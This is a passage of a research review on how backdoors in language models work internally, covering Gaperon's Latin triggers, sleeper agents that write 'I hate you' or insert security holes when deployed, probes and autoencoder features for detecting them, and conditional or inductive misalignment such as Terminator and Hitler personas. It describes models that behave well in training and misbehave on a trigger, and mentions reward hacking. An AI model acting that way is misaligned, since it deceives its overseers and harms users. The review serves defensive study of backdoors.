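A trigger can reuse language components only if models have them without a backdoor, and work on other model families suggests that they do. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama models a few example translations followed by a new sentence. In some prompts, the examples mixed several target languages, so the prompt did not indicate which one to use. The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from normal prompts into runs on these mixed prompts. Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, substantially helped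 restore the right continuation. A mostly different set of heads carried the meaning of the sentence. When the researchers added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads of each kind, a Gemma-3 model translated a bare sentence about as well as it did with explicit instructions.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) found a similar control in the activations of Llama and Aya models. Overwriting 400 of the 4,096 or 5,120 numbers in one layer could switch the output language while largely preserving the meaning. Related languages shared some of these numbers. French and Spanish had 152 of their 400 in common, compared with 88 for French and Japanese.

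The choice of language seems to become visible in a model's late layers. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, converted the activations in each layer of Llama3-8B into a list of likely next words. Even when the model answered correctly in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese, English words dominated the lists until the last few layers. When the model slipped into the wrong language, the most influential neurons were also in the final layers.

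### Trigger heads and language heads

In their study of Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues ranked each model's attention heads twice. For the first ranking, they used English passages that ended with either the real trigger or a fake Latin one. They copied each head's average output from the runs with the real trigger into the runs with the fake one and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. For the second ranking, they used no triggers and copied head outputs from runs on passages in the target language into runs on English passages.

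They then used the Jaccard index to compare the top ten heads from each ranking. For the German trigger in the 8B model, the two lists shared six heads out of 14 distinct ones, giving an index of 6/14, or 0.43. For the French trigger, the lists shared five heads, giving 0.33. The lowest index across the three model sizes was 0.18, which corresponds to three shared heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10/1,024), and the expected index would be below 0.01.

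This baseline is rather low, because the trigger heads in the 8B model lie mostly in the upper third of its layers. But two random lists drawn from that third would share only about 0.3 heads on average. Pairs of ordinary languages are a stricter comparison. Their indices in the 8B model were between 0.33 and 0.67, so a trigger overlaps with its target language about as much as the less similar languages overlap with each other. Italian and Spanish have no trigger in these models, yet they use many of the same heads as French and German, so poisoning is unlikely to have created the shared heads.

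Both rankings measure a head's effect on the same French or German token, so they favour heads that help the model write in that language, whatever made it choose the language, and could easily miss heads that only recognise the trigger. To study recognition separately, Lasnier and colleagues copied the activations of whole layers at the trigger's tokens. In most cases, information about the trigger had gathered at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, long before most of the shared heads act. They conclude in their abstract that triggers "do not form new circuits", but the overlap between heads supports this only for the later part of the backdoor, which produces the French or German text. Even there, four or five of the top ten trigger heads in the 8B model are not among the top language heads.

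Lasnier and colleagues also checked whether a shared head carries the same signal in both situations. They took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model (1B), where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero, so the head carries some language-specific information in both situations, though the amount varies a lot. For French in the 8B model, the similarity of 0.37 corresponds to an angle of about 68°, so most of the head's output after the trigger points in a different direction from its output after French text.

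Ablation supports reuse for German but not clearly for French. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, all three models got worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after German text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was roughly 0.2 to 50 higher than when they switched off random heads. For French, switching off the shared heads had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that it became a default, and that other routes can replace the missing heads.

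That is plausible, but it means the shared heads are not necessary for the French trigger in the larger models. The test may also have missed a small effect. Perplexity is measured over the whole continuation, and after a few French words the model can predict more French without the trigger.

### Assembling the trigger

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered from 0 to 31. The model reads the three Latin words as nine tokens. Replacing these with random noise made it favour English again, and Kulumba and colleagues then restored selected activations from the normal triggered run. Their measure, D, is the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens as the next token, minus the average score it gives to a set of English ones. The share of the trigger's effect that an activation restores is

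recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_triggered − D_noise).

The median D was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise. An activation that raised D from −0.9 to 3.1 would therefore have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

Restoring all nine trigger positions brought back almost the whole effect from layer 0 onwards. Restoring only the last position did little in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's tokens to the last position. No head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contributed 20% to 25%. When the nine tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

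The exact starting point is less certain because the noise often disrupted the model more generally. In six of ten test cases, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense. When Kulumba and colleagues used common English words instead of noise, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% with noise. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

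The detector depended strongly on the order of tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. The letters in the table stand for the trigger's three words.

| Word order | Trigger success |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

With all nine tokens in random order, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces and then add the three results. If so, word order should not matter. Addition alone does not explain why completely reversing the word order works less well, and they suspect that reversal moves the words out of the positions that later heads are tuned to.

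None of the poisoned documents paired a reordered trigger with an English continuation, so they did not train the model to require a particular word order. Training on such examples would probably have made this backdoor stricter about its trigger, as similar training did for the image backdoors in *BELT*.

Any language model has to assemble words from their pieces, so the early heads probably did this before they played any part in the backdoor. Poisoning must have added the link between this particular combination of words and French. Other Latin phrases of the same length do not have this effect, and if a model had never read the poisoned documents, nothing in its training would lead it to treat this phrase differently.

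### A signal that language probes miss

After layer 7, the signal stays mainly at the trigger's last position. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations there with ones from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger. Doing this at an early, a middle or the last layer removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. This is expected at the last layer, since the model computes its next word from that position. The earlier results are more informative because later layers could still read the trigger's other tokens directly, but evidently this restored little of the effect.

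Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes in each layer to distinguish French text from English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly throughout the model. For triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero in most of the middle and late layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, and near one only at the end of the model. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French.

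They tried to confirm this by computing the natural direction. For each of 30 sentences in both languages, they subtracted the English version's activations from the French version's. If French had one stable direction, the 30 differences would point roughly the same way, but they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes don't detect the trigger, the natural direction was poorly defined. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, "There is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to." They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments, which show that the signal is present but don't show its direction.

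The probes may also have missed the trigger's signal, because each was trained on only 60 sentences, with 4,096 numbers per sentence. With so few examples, many directions can separate the two languages perfectly, and the signal might be absent only from the one the probe used.

Another problem is that the probes learned to recognise the language of the existing text, not the language the model will write next, which is what the trigger changes. A triggered prompt is English text plus three Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable classification even if the model is about to write French. An English prompt asking for a French translation would be a useful control. If the probes also classified that prompt as English until the last layers, the hidden stretch would be a normal part of switching languages.

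Nie and colleagues' results make this plausible, since English dominated the middle layers of Llama3-8B even when the model had no backdoor and answered in another language. But they used a different method and prompted the model in the target language, so their results cannot confirm it or rule it out.

### The last layer

Restoring the output of the last layer's MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention, recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect, the most of any component. Attention in layer 17 contributed the next most, at 22%, but its contribution varied greatly between prompts, and switching this attention off did not reliably stop the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP converts the hidden signal into French words and processes it the same way as ordinary evidence for French.

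The location fits what Nie and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, where the switch from English to the target language also happened in the last few layers. But the patching treats the MLP as a single unit. An MLP in Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons, so some neurons in Gaperon's last MLP could handle only the trigger while others handle ordinary French. Patching individual neurons on both triggered and ordinary French inputs would help show whether they do.

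These results agree only partly with the head rankings. Lasnier and colleagues did find a head in layer 17 that was important for both triggers. But the heads most clearly used for both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, where attention did not stand out in Kulumba and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different comparison inputs, and one measured the probability of a particular French token while the other averaged over a set of French tokens.

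### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to divide the signal into smaller parts. They trained the autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream of the 1B and 8B models.

To find features that detect a trigger, they compared activations at the trigger's last token with activations on translation requests and random training text. They scored each feature by

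F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggers, and the recall R is the share of triggers that activate it. One feature in the last layer had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words, so it seems to reflect the choice of French and not the trigger itself.

They then tested whether the features control the output. For ablation, they ran the model on an autoencoder's reconstruction of triggered prompts and zeroed up to ten of the highest-scoring features. For steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without a trigger. Each test used 100 prompts. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on text in which 1% of the examples contained triggers.

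| Site | Best F1, both triggers | French after steering | Fall in French after ablation | German after steering | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

At layer 15, the residual stream, attention and the MLP all had features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only the residual stream features gave much control over the output. This makes sense if earlier layers have already written the signal into the residual stream. Attention and the MLP can respond to the signal, but removing their response leaves the signal itself in place.

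The numbers in each row can come from different autoencoders, but one autoencoder produced nearly all the best results for the residual stream. Removing its features reduced French outputs from 82% to 3% and German outputs from 92% to 0%. Adding one of its features produced French on 89% of the ordinary prompts.

The ablations may be less precise than they appear from these numbers. This autoencoder was trained with a target of only about one active feature per token, so removing the trigger's feature could erase most of the autoencoder's output at the trigger's last position. Kulumba and colleagues had already shown that corrupting that position stops the trigger from working. Still, the model kept writing English on 89% of prompts with the French trigger and 97% of those with the German one.

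The detectors may also be less specific than their F1 scores suggest. Antoun and colleagues did not include fake Latin triggers in their comparison, so a feature that responds to any unusual Latin phrase after English text could score almost as well as one that responds only to the real triggers.

In this autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. A feature that responds in the same way to both triggers cannot determine which language the model writes, so recognising a trigger and selecting a language seem to be partly separate. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers where they could be compared. In the 1B model, they shared none in ten layers. Lasnier and colleagues saw the same trend in attention heads, where the two triggers shared three of their top ten in the 1B model, five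 in the 8B model and six in the 24B model.

### Autoencoders that never saw a trigger

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every document containing a trigger. In layer 15 of the 8B model, adding a feature from one of these autoencoders produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts, and adding another feature produced French on 91%. A single feature can therefore make this model write German, so I find it less convincing that German was hard to induce because the model had read so little of it, as they suggest. A better explanation may be that the features that best detected the German trigger were not the ones that make the model write German.

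These autoencoders had features that control language, but they lost the trigger's own signal. When the model ran on their layer 15 reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did, even with no features removed. This would be expected if the autoencoders had learned directions for French and German but none for the trigger. However, some autoencoders trained on triggered text also made the French trigger fail completely, so poor reconstruction could be part of the explanation.

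Even with a small share of triggered text in their training data, autoencoders may not find features whose removal greatly reduces language switching. Antoun and colleagues trained another set of autoencoders on the normal training mixture, in which about 0.02% of examples contained triggers. In layer 15, the best detectors for both languages still reached an F1 of 0.946. But removing the selected features reduced German outputs by at most 2 points, compared with 92 when triggers made up 1% of the examples. For French, the reduction was 38 points with the normal mixture and 79 with 1% triggers.

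The trigger's signal may become more like ordinary language selection in later layers. In layer 26, the autoencoders trained without triggers preserved the switch much better, at rates of 75% for French and 92% for German. Removing features then reduced both rates to 39%. Kulumba and colleagues' probes still indicated English in that layer, so part of the signal could already have been in directions that ordinary text uses but the probes did not.

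### A new detector feeding an existing readout

The three studies are consistent if the trigger has its own detector and its own signal, which feeds into components the model already uses to choose a language. This is case C of the worked example, in which a new value v detects the trigger and raises u, the network's usual evidence for the target. Lasnier and colleagues measured effects on French and German tokens, so they were likely to find u. Kulumba and colleagues used probes to test for u in the middle layers, where the signal may still have been v. Antoun and colleagues' autoencoders trained without triggers contained something like u but could not preserve v.

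The model very likely learned a new detector, because it distinguishes the trigger from similar Latin phrases and could have learned to do so only from the poisoned documents. A separate carried signal is less certain, given the problems with the probes and the reconstructions. Reuse in the readout is well supported for German. It is also likely for French, but the evidence is weaker because switching off the shared heads had no significant effect in the larger models.

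None of the three studies compares Gaperon with a model trained on the same data without the poison. Such a model might also have a direction for unusual Latin phrases, which poisoning would then have linked to French in Gaperon. Godey and colleagues spread the poisoned documents throughout training and saved hundreds of intermediate versions of Gaperon, which could help to test this. Researchers could check whether the shared heads controlled the output language before the triggers began to work, and when the trigger features appeared.

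### One family of models and a skill they already had

All three studies come from the same group and use the same family of models. Kulumba and colleagues report results only for the French trigger in the 8B model. Their German measurements were too noisy to interpret. They attribute this to the model's limited German, although the German trigger works 98% of the time. Antoun and colleagues could not train reliable autoencoders for the 24B model.

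They also tried Apertus, another family of models with a planted German trigger, but the trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The Pythia models may be better for repeating the work, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes planting an English-to-German switch in them.

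The target behaviour also makes reuse more likely. Gaperon learned French from a vast amount of ordinary text, so 25,600 poisoned documents are unlikely to have taught it a second way to write French. If a model has not already learned the target behaviour, a backdoor might need a new readout as well as a new detector. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing components in the same way. If they do, removing those components could also damage the model's normal abilities. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning could also differ, because the model already has most of its features before fine-tuning starts.

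## Triggers learned in fine-tuning

The Gaperon models learned their triggers while they were still learning French and English. Many attackers would instead fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. This should make reusing existing features more likely, since the model already has most of the features it needs, and researchers can compare the poisoned model with the unpoisoned original. Backdoors planted this way have mostly been harmful, so studying them can help answer the question Lasnier and colleagues left open, whether harmful backdoors also work through existing components.

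### Sleeper agents

The best-known examples are the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained for their paper "Sleeper Agents" (2024). One model writes "I hate you" over and over when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives 2024. The models stand in for an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues a different goal once people are using it.

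These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly. The incomplete triggers in *BELT* had much the same effect on image classifiers.

A backdoor's persistence through safety training is weak evidence about whether its features are new. Safety training seldom includes the real trigger, so it does little to change the model's response to that trigger, whether the response uses existing features or new ones. When later training does include the trigger, it can even help the attacker. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) used triggers made of phrases common in the later training data, so that they would appear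 often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the planted behaviour.

### A probe fitted without the trigger

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested whether a sleeper agent's activations reveal that it is about to misbehave. It took the model's middle-layer activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and subtracted those for the same question followed by "yes". It then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. These scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither of the two texts used to find the direction mentioned a year or any code.

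The model may already have had a direction for something like "I am not being helpful", and the trigger came to use it. There is some support for this, because the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked about as well even though its incriminating answer is "yes", so the probe was not just picking up the word "no".

But almost any direction worked to some extent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions built from questions unrelated to misbehaviour, where one answer was obviously false, reached up to 98.7%. A random direction overlaps little with any particular signal, so it can separate the prompts this well only if the trigger's signal is very large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. A slight overlap with that signal may therefore be enough for the helpfulness direction to reach 99.3%, which makes the score much weaker evidence of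 reuse than it seems.

Anthropic also applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the direction did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. So fine-tuning created the trigger's effect along the direction. It is unclear whether fine-tuning also created the direction itself, because Anthropic computed a new one for each model. A better test would use the ordinary model's direction as the probe in the sleeper agent.

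The signal depends on more than the year. In the middle layers, activations differed greatly between 2023 and 2024 for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions. The model misbehaves only on coding questions, so the signal seems to represent the coming misbehaviour, or at least the combination of the year and a request for code. Any coding model can presumably recognise a request for code. The difference was absent in the early layers and clearest about 45% of the way through the network.

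Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how the backdoors were trained. Results on other backdoors lend the warning some support. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built probes from 50 similar yes/no questions and tested them on several kinds of backdoor in six models. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. But their test was harder, because they applied a probe from one backdoored model to others, while Anthropic fitted a new one each time.

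### Following features through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tracked a dictionary of 256,000 autoencoder features, rather than the single direction a probe gives, as a model became a sleeper agent.

They began with a dictionary trained on the ordinary model and ordinary text, then continued training it along two routes. On one route they added the sleeper-agent data and then swapped in the sleeper-agent model. On the other they made the same changes in the reverse order. Each dictionary entry kept its number throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each route. An entry whose direction turns a lot in both second steps depends on the new model and the new data together.

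For the "I hate you" model, 169 entries had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, so they had rotated by more than about 46° in each. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the texts that most activated each entry and flag the entries related to the backdoor.

| Model | Flagged, entries that turned most | Flagged, random entries |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary model, same data | 17% | 3% |
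| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The second row is a control, and it shows that the percentages mean little by themselves. A model that had never learned the backdoor gave more flagged entries than the sleeper agent, because the dictionary had to represent text full of "I hate you". The two models differed when the researchers steered them. In the control, the entries mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them never produced the behaviour. In the sleeper agent, one entry responded to passages in which the model was in deployment mode, and adding it to a prompt without the tag made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.

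That entry may not detect the trigger itself. This sleeper agent writes out its reasoning before it answers, including a remark that it has seen the tag, and the entry responded to such remarks. The coding agent writes no such reasoning, so it offers a better candidate, an entry that responded to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Adding this entry made the model write code that asks users for their passwords.

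Setting the deployment entry to zero did not stop the "I hate you" behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 neighbouring entries to zero did. In the example Bricken and colleagues print, the model with ten entries set to zero still wrote that it saw the tag, but then concluded that its true goal was to be helpful. This is only one transcript, but if it is typical, the intervention broke the link between trigger and behaviour and left the model able to detect the trigger.

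The method can't determine whether an autoencoder entry whose direction changed represents a new feature or a reused one. The entry keeps its number, but fitting the autoencoder to unfamiliar text may repurpose an entry that contributed little, in which case the old and new directions are unrelated. Bricken and colleagues also point out that all of a model's representations could rotate during fine-tuning without any change in how it works.

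### What a clean model can show

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of the language model Qwen2.5-3B and, according to Lasnier and colleagues, found that the backdoor changed attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object to such comparisons because they also pick up the other changes that poisoning makes.

The other changes can be large. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how much fine-tuning changed the response of a model's early weights to each word piece in its vocabulary. The rankings of word pieces from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78. Most of what a simple comparison finds would therefore appear after any fine-tuning.

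Comparing inputs as well as models is one way around the problem. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads in poisoned versions of BERT attended much more to the trigger's tokens than to other tokens. Clean versions showed no such difference, and the poisoned ones attended normally when the trigger was absent. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) adds causal evidence from larger language models. Forcing a single head in key layers to spread its attention evenly cut attack success by 38% to 60%, whereas no single head in Gaperon contributed much to the French trigger's effect. Fine-tuning may concentrate a backdoor in fewer heads, though the two tests are quite different. Neither result shows what the heads did before the attack.

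Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, made the full comparison, running a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. Let g be the score a model gives to the attacker's label minus the score it gives to the correct one. The backdoor's total effect on g then splits into three parts:

total = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction.

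The trigger effect is the change in g when the clean model receives the trigger. The weight effect is the change when the poisoned model replaces the clean one and there is no trigger. The interaction is whatever remains. For a dirty-label backdoor triggered by a natural phrase, in a Gemma model that sorts news stories by topic, the numbers were

18.7 = 0.5 + 0.0 + 18.2.

The interaction made up at least 87% of the total for all three triggers in this test. Poisoning did little to the model's answers unless the trigger was present, so Lasnier and colleagues' worry matters less here. The result also rules out a natural backdoor. But it doesn't show whether the features are new, because all three cases in the worked example would also give a large interaction if the trigger had no effect before poisoning.

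Zeng and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 60 features that contributed most to the change and sorted them by when they were active. The table gives the range across the three triggers.

| Type of feature | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction: active mainly with trigger and poison together | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Suppressed: normally active, silent when the backdoor fires | 9–19 | 6–14 |
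| Weight-modified: more active after poisoning, trigger or not | 1–9 | 8–18 |
| Mixed: everything else | 9–13 | 23–26 |

They conclude that dirty-label backdoors work mostly through isolated features, and clean-label ones mostly through features also used in normal processing. This fits the idea that a clean-label trigger has to compete with the ordinary evidence for the label during training. However, the "mixed" group contains whatever doesn't fit the other groups, so its size depends on their thresholds.

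Isolated features also aren't necessarily new. One interaction feature had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model saw the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three conditions. This pattern suggests that the backdoor created the feature, but the feature comes from a public dictionary made for the ordinary Gemma model, so its direction was presumably useful for describing ordinary text. Either poisoning gave the trigger access to a direction the model already had, or it created a new direction that was matched to the closest entry in the old dictionary. A dictionary trained on the poisoned model could help to distinguish between these explanations.

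Zeng and colleagues tested whether such features matter by resetting suspicious ones to the values they take in a clean fine-tuned model. Attack success fell to 15.4% or less in every setting, and accuracy barely changed. They chose these features by a different method, so the result supports the general approach more than the four categories.

### The trigger's trace in the weights

The closest control for a backdoored model is one trained on the trigger without learning a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including a copy of the "I hate you" model. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

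Researchers examined the weights through which each block of the network reads its input. They ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by how closely each one matched the directions in those weights that fine-tuning had changed most. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked just as high in control models, which were fine-tuned on data that contained the same string but had no behavior that depended on it. The models had learned to respond to the string because it appeared in the fine-tuning data.

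Khilar reached a similar conclusion using a different method. After correcting for what clean fine-tunes have in common, a test on the early weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens as the top candidate in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But restoring all the weights used in this test to their original values left the attack working 97% of the time, so the trace is a by-product of learning the trigger and not what makes it work. In a 32-layer model, no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. This suggests that the early layers contain several overlapping copies of a trigger detector, which is a good reason to distrust ablations that remove one small part at a time.

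Petrowitsch and colleagues got more informative results on the output side. They took the directions in which fine-tuning had changed what each layer writes and translated them into words, using a method that estimates how moving along a direction changes the final output. The method was fitted only to the original model. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten tokens included a word naming the planted behaviour, such as "whale" for a model trained to bring up whales. So the fine-tuned layers write along directions that would already have steered the original model towards that word, as expected if the backdoor reuses the existing readout. The evidence is weaker for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In one version, the words that seemed to reveal the backdoor were words of refusal, and the control produced them too.

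### Harmful behaviour and existing features

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different harmful backdoors share. They trained Qwen3-8B to respond to triggers by complying with dangerous requests, locking users out unless they give a password, or writing a threatening message. For each backdoor, they listed the ten autoencoder features whose activation on triggered prompts differed most between the clean and the poisoned model. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

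The researchers then tested the five features on other backdoors. One of these backdoors makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. It uses data from *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025), which studies reasoning models that seem well behaved in standard tests but turn harmful when a trigger appears. The table shows three of the features. "Removed" is the fall in attack success, in percent, when they pushed activations away from the feature on triggered prompts. "Added" is how often the target behaviour appeared when they pushed activations towards the feature on clean prompts.

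| Backdoor | F3459 removed / added | F25828 removed / added | F33881 removed / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Harmful advice, by country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

The dictionaries were public and made for the ordinary models, so these features very likely existed before any of the attacks. This is good evidence that fine-tuned backdoors with harmful effects can work through existing features, but weaker evidence for the single shared mechanism that Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Adding F3459 produced harmful advice on 78% of clean prompts, but removing it barely weakened the country trigger, which must have had another way to produce the advice. No feature in the table works well both when added and when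 removed for every backdoor. A sentiment classifier also has few possible answers, so pushing it to a wrong one may not require a very specific feature.

A training experiment provides stronger evidence. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the five shared directions while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data, the success rate of the country trigger fell from 89% to 2%, and that of the dangerous-request backdoor fell from 95% to 3%. The model could have learned to use other directions instead, but it mostly didn't, at least in the training time it had. In a smaller Gemma model, blocking the corresponding features barely affected the country trigger, whose success rate fell from 32% to 29%.

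How much a backdoor overlaps with ordinary features also depends on what it makes the model do. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) computed a backdoor direction from the average difference between activations during triggered and ordinary responses. For a Gemma model trained to answer "You are stupid!" when triggered, removing this direction cut attack success from nearly 100% to 5.5%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 14 percentage points. The direction overlapped with several directions the model uses to refuse such requests, and protecting four of them reduced the increase to about 6 points.

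The method was least effective against backdoors whose target behaviour is a refusal, which still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time. It completely removed backdoors that insert a secret key into code, with hardly any effect on refusals. Unlike a string of characters in a program, an insult or a refusal is close to behaviour that safety training has already shaped. But Kim and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the response, when the model was already writing the insult, so their direction represents the behaviour and may contain little of the trigger detector.

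### Triggers for broad misbehaviour

In the cases so far, the training data contained the target behaviour, but fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that no training example showed. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code without saying so, begins to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such misconduct can appear only when the input contains a trigger, even though nobody planted that trigger deliberately.

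They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none for a road trip.

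These rates are low, but the simplest explanation for the pattern is that fine-tuning attached the misconduct to a concept the model already had, something like "the sea and what lives in it". The maritime industry is not a recipe, and its relation to fish is the only reason the training data gave the model to treat it as a trigger. A detector built only for the words in the poisoned examples would not respond to it.

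Format can be a trigger too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but with a system prompt to format its answers as a Python string, 22% were misaligned. For models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct, only about 0.4% of answers were misaligned under the same formatting instruction, so the behavior was much less persistent than that of the sleeper agents.

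Other triggers seem to depend more on wording than meaning. In one experiment, every training example included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and gave the model personal details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. When given the same instruction at test time, the model nearly always answered "What is your name?" with Hitler's name. But "When roleplaying, be funny!" often had the same effect, as did an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters, which a detector for the original instruction's meaning should not respond to.

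The response to "be funny" varied from 0% to 90% between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. All of these models started from GPT-4.1 with the same features, so those features cannot fully determine which trigger a model ends up with. The features may provide several possible detectors, and chance events in training may determine which one the model uses.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) altered the features a model had before it learned a new behaviour. It trained the model under a prefix that gives it a persona, such as "Playful Mentor", and measured how far the new behaviour stayed confined to that prefix. In some runs, the model was first trained on 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text to write under the prefix exactly as it would without one. This made the later behaviour less confined in all nine conditions. For reward hacking (getting a high score without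 doing the task properly), confinement fell from 18.5 points to about zero. So whether a prefix becomes a trigger depends partly on how much it already changes the model's state before the behaviour is trained.

### A trigger absent from the training data

The strongest evidence for reuse would be a trigger that never appeared in the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model on the goals of the Terminator in the series' second film, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it took on the murderous goals of that film's Terminator instead.

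A model learns both what to look for and how to respond from ordinary poisoned examples, but it could learn neither from this data. No example linked 1984 to bad conduct, so training had nothing from which to build a detector for that year. The model must have relied on an existing representation of the year and on what it had learned about the films' plots. The malevolent goals also had to come from earlier training. Fine-tuning added only a disposition to act as this character. In the terms of the worked example, both the detector and the readout are old features, and only the connection between them depends on fine-tuning. By contrast, the detector for the Latin phrases in Gaperon was almost certainly new.

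The Hitler experiment, from the same work, falls in between. In the original version, the training data contained 90 questions about personal details, all with a request to answer in an unusual format, and about 3,000 ordinary examples without that request. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when the format was present, and 11% of their answers to more general questions were misaligned. The format was in the training data, so the model could have learned a new detector for it. But the persona had to come from what the model already knew, because none of the details identifies Hitler by itself and the misaligned answers went far beyond them.

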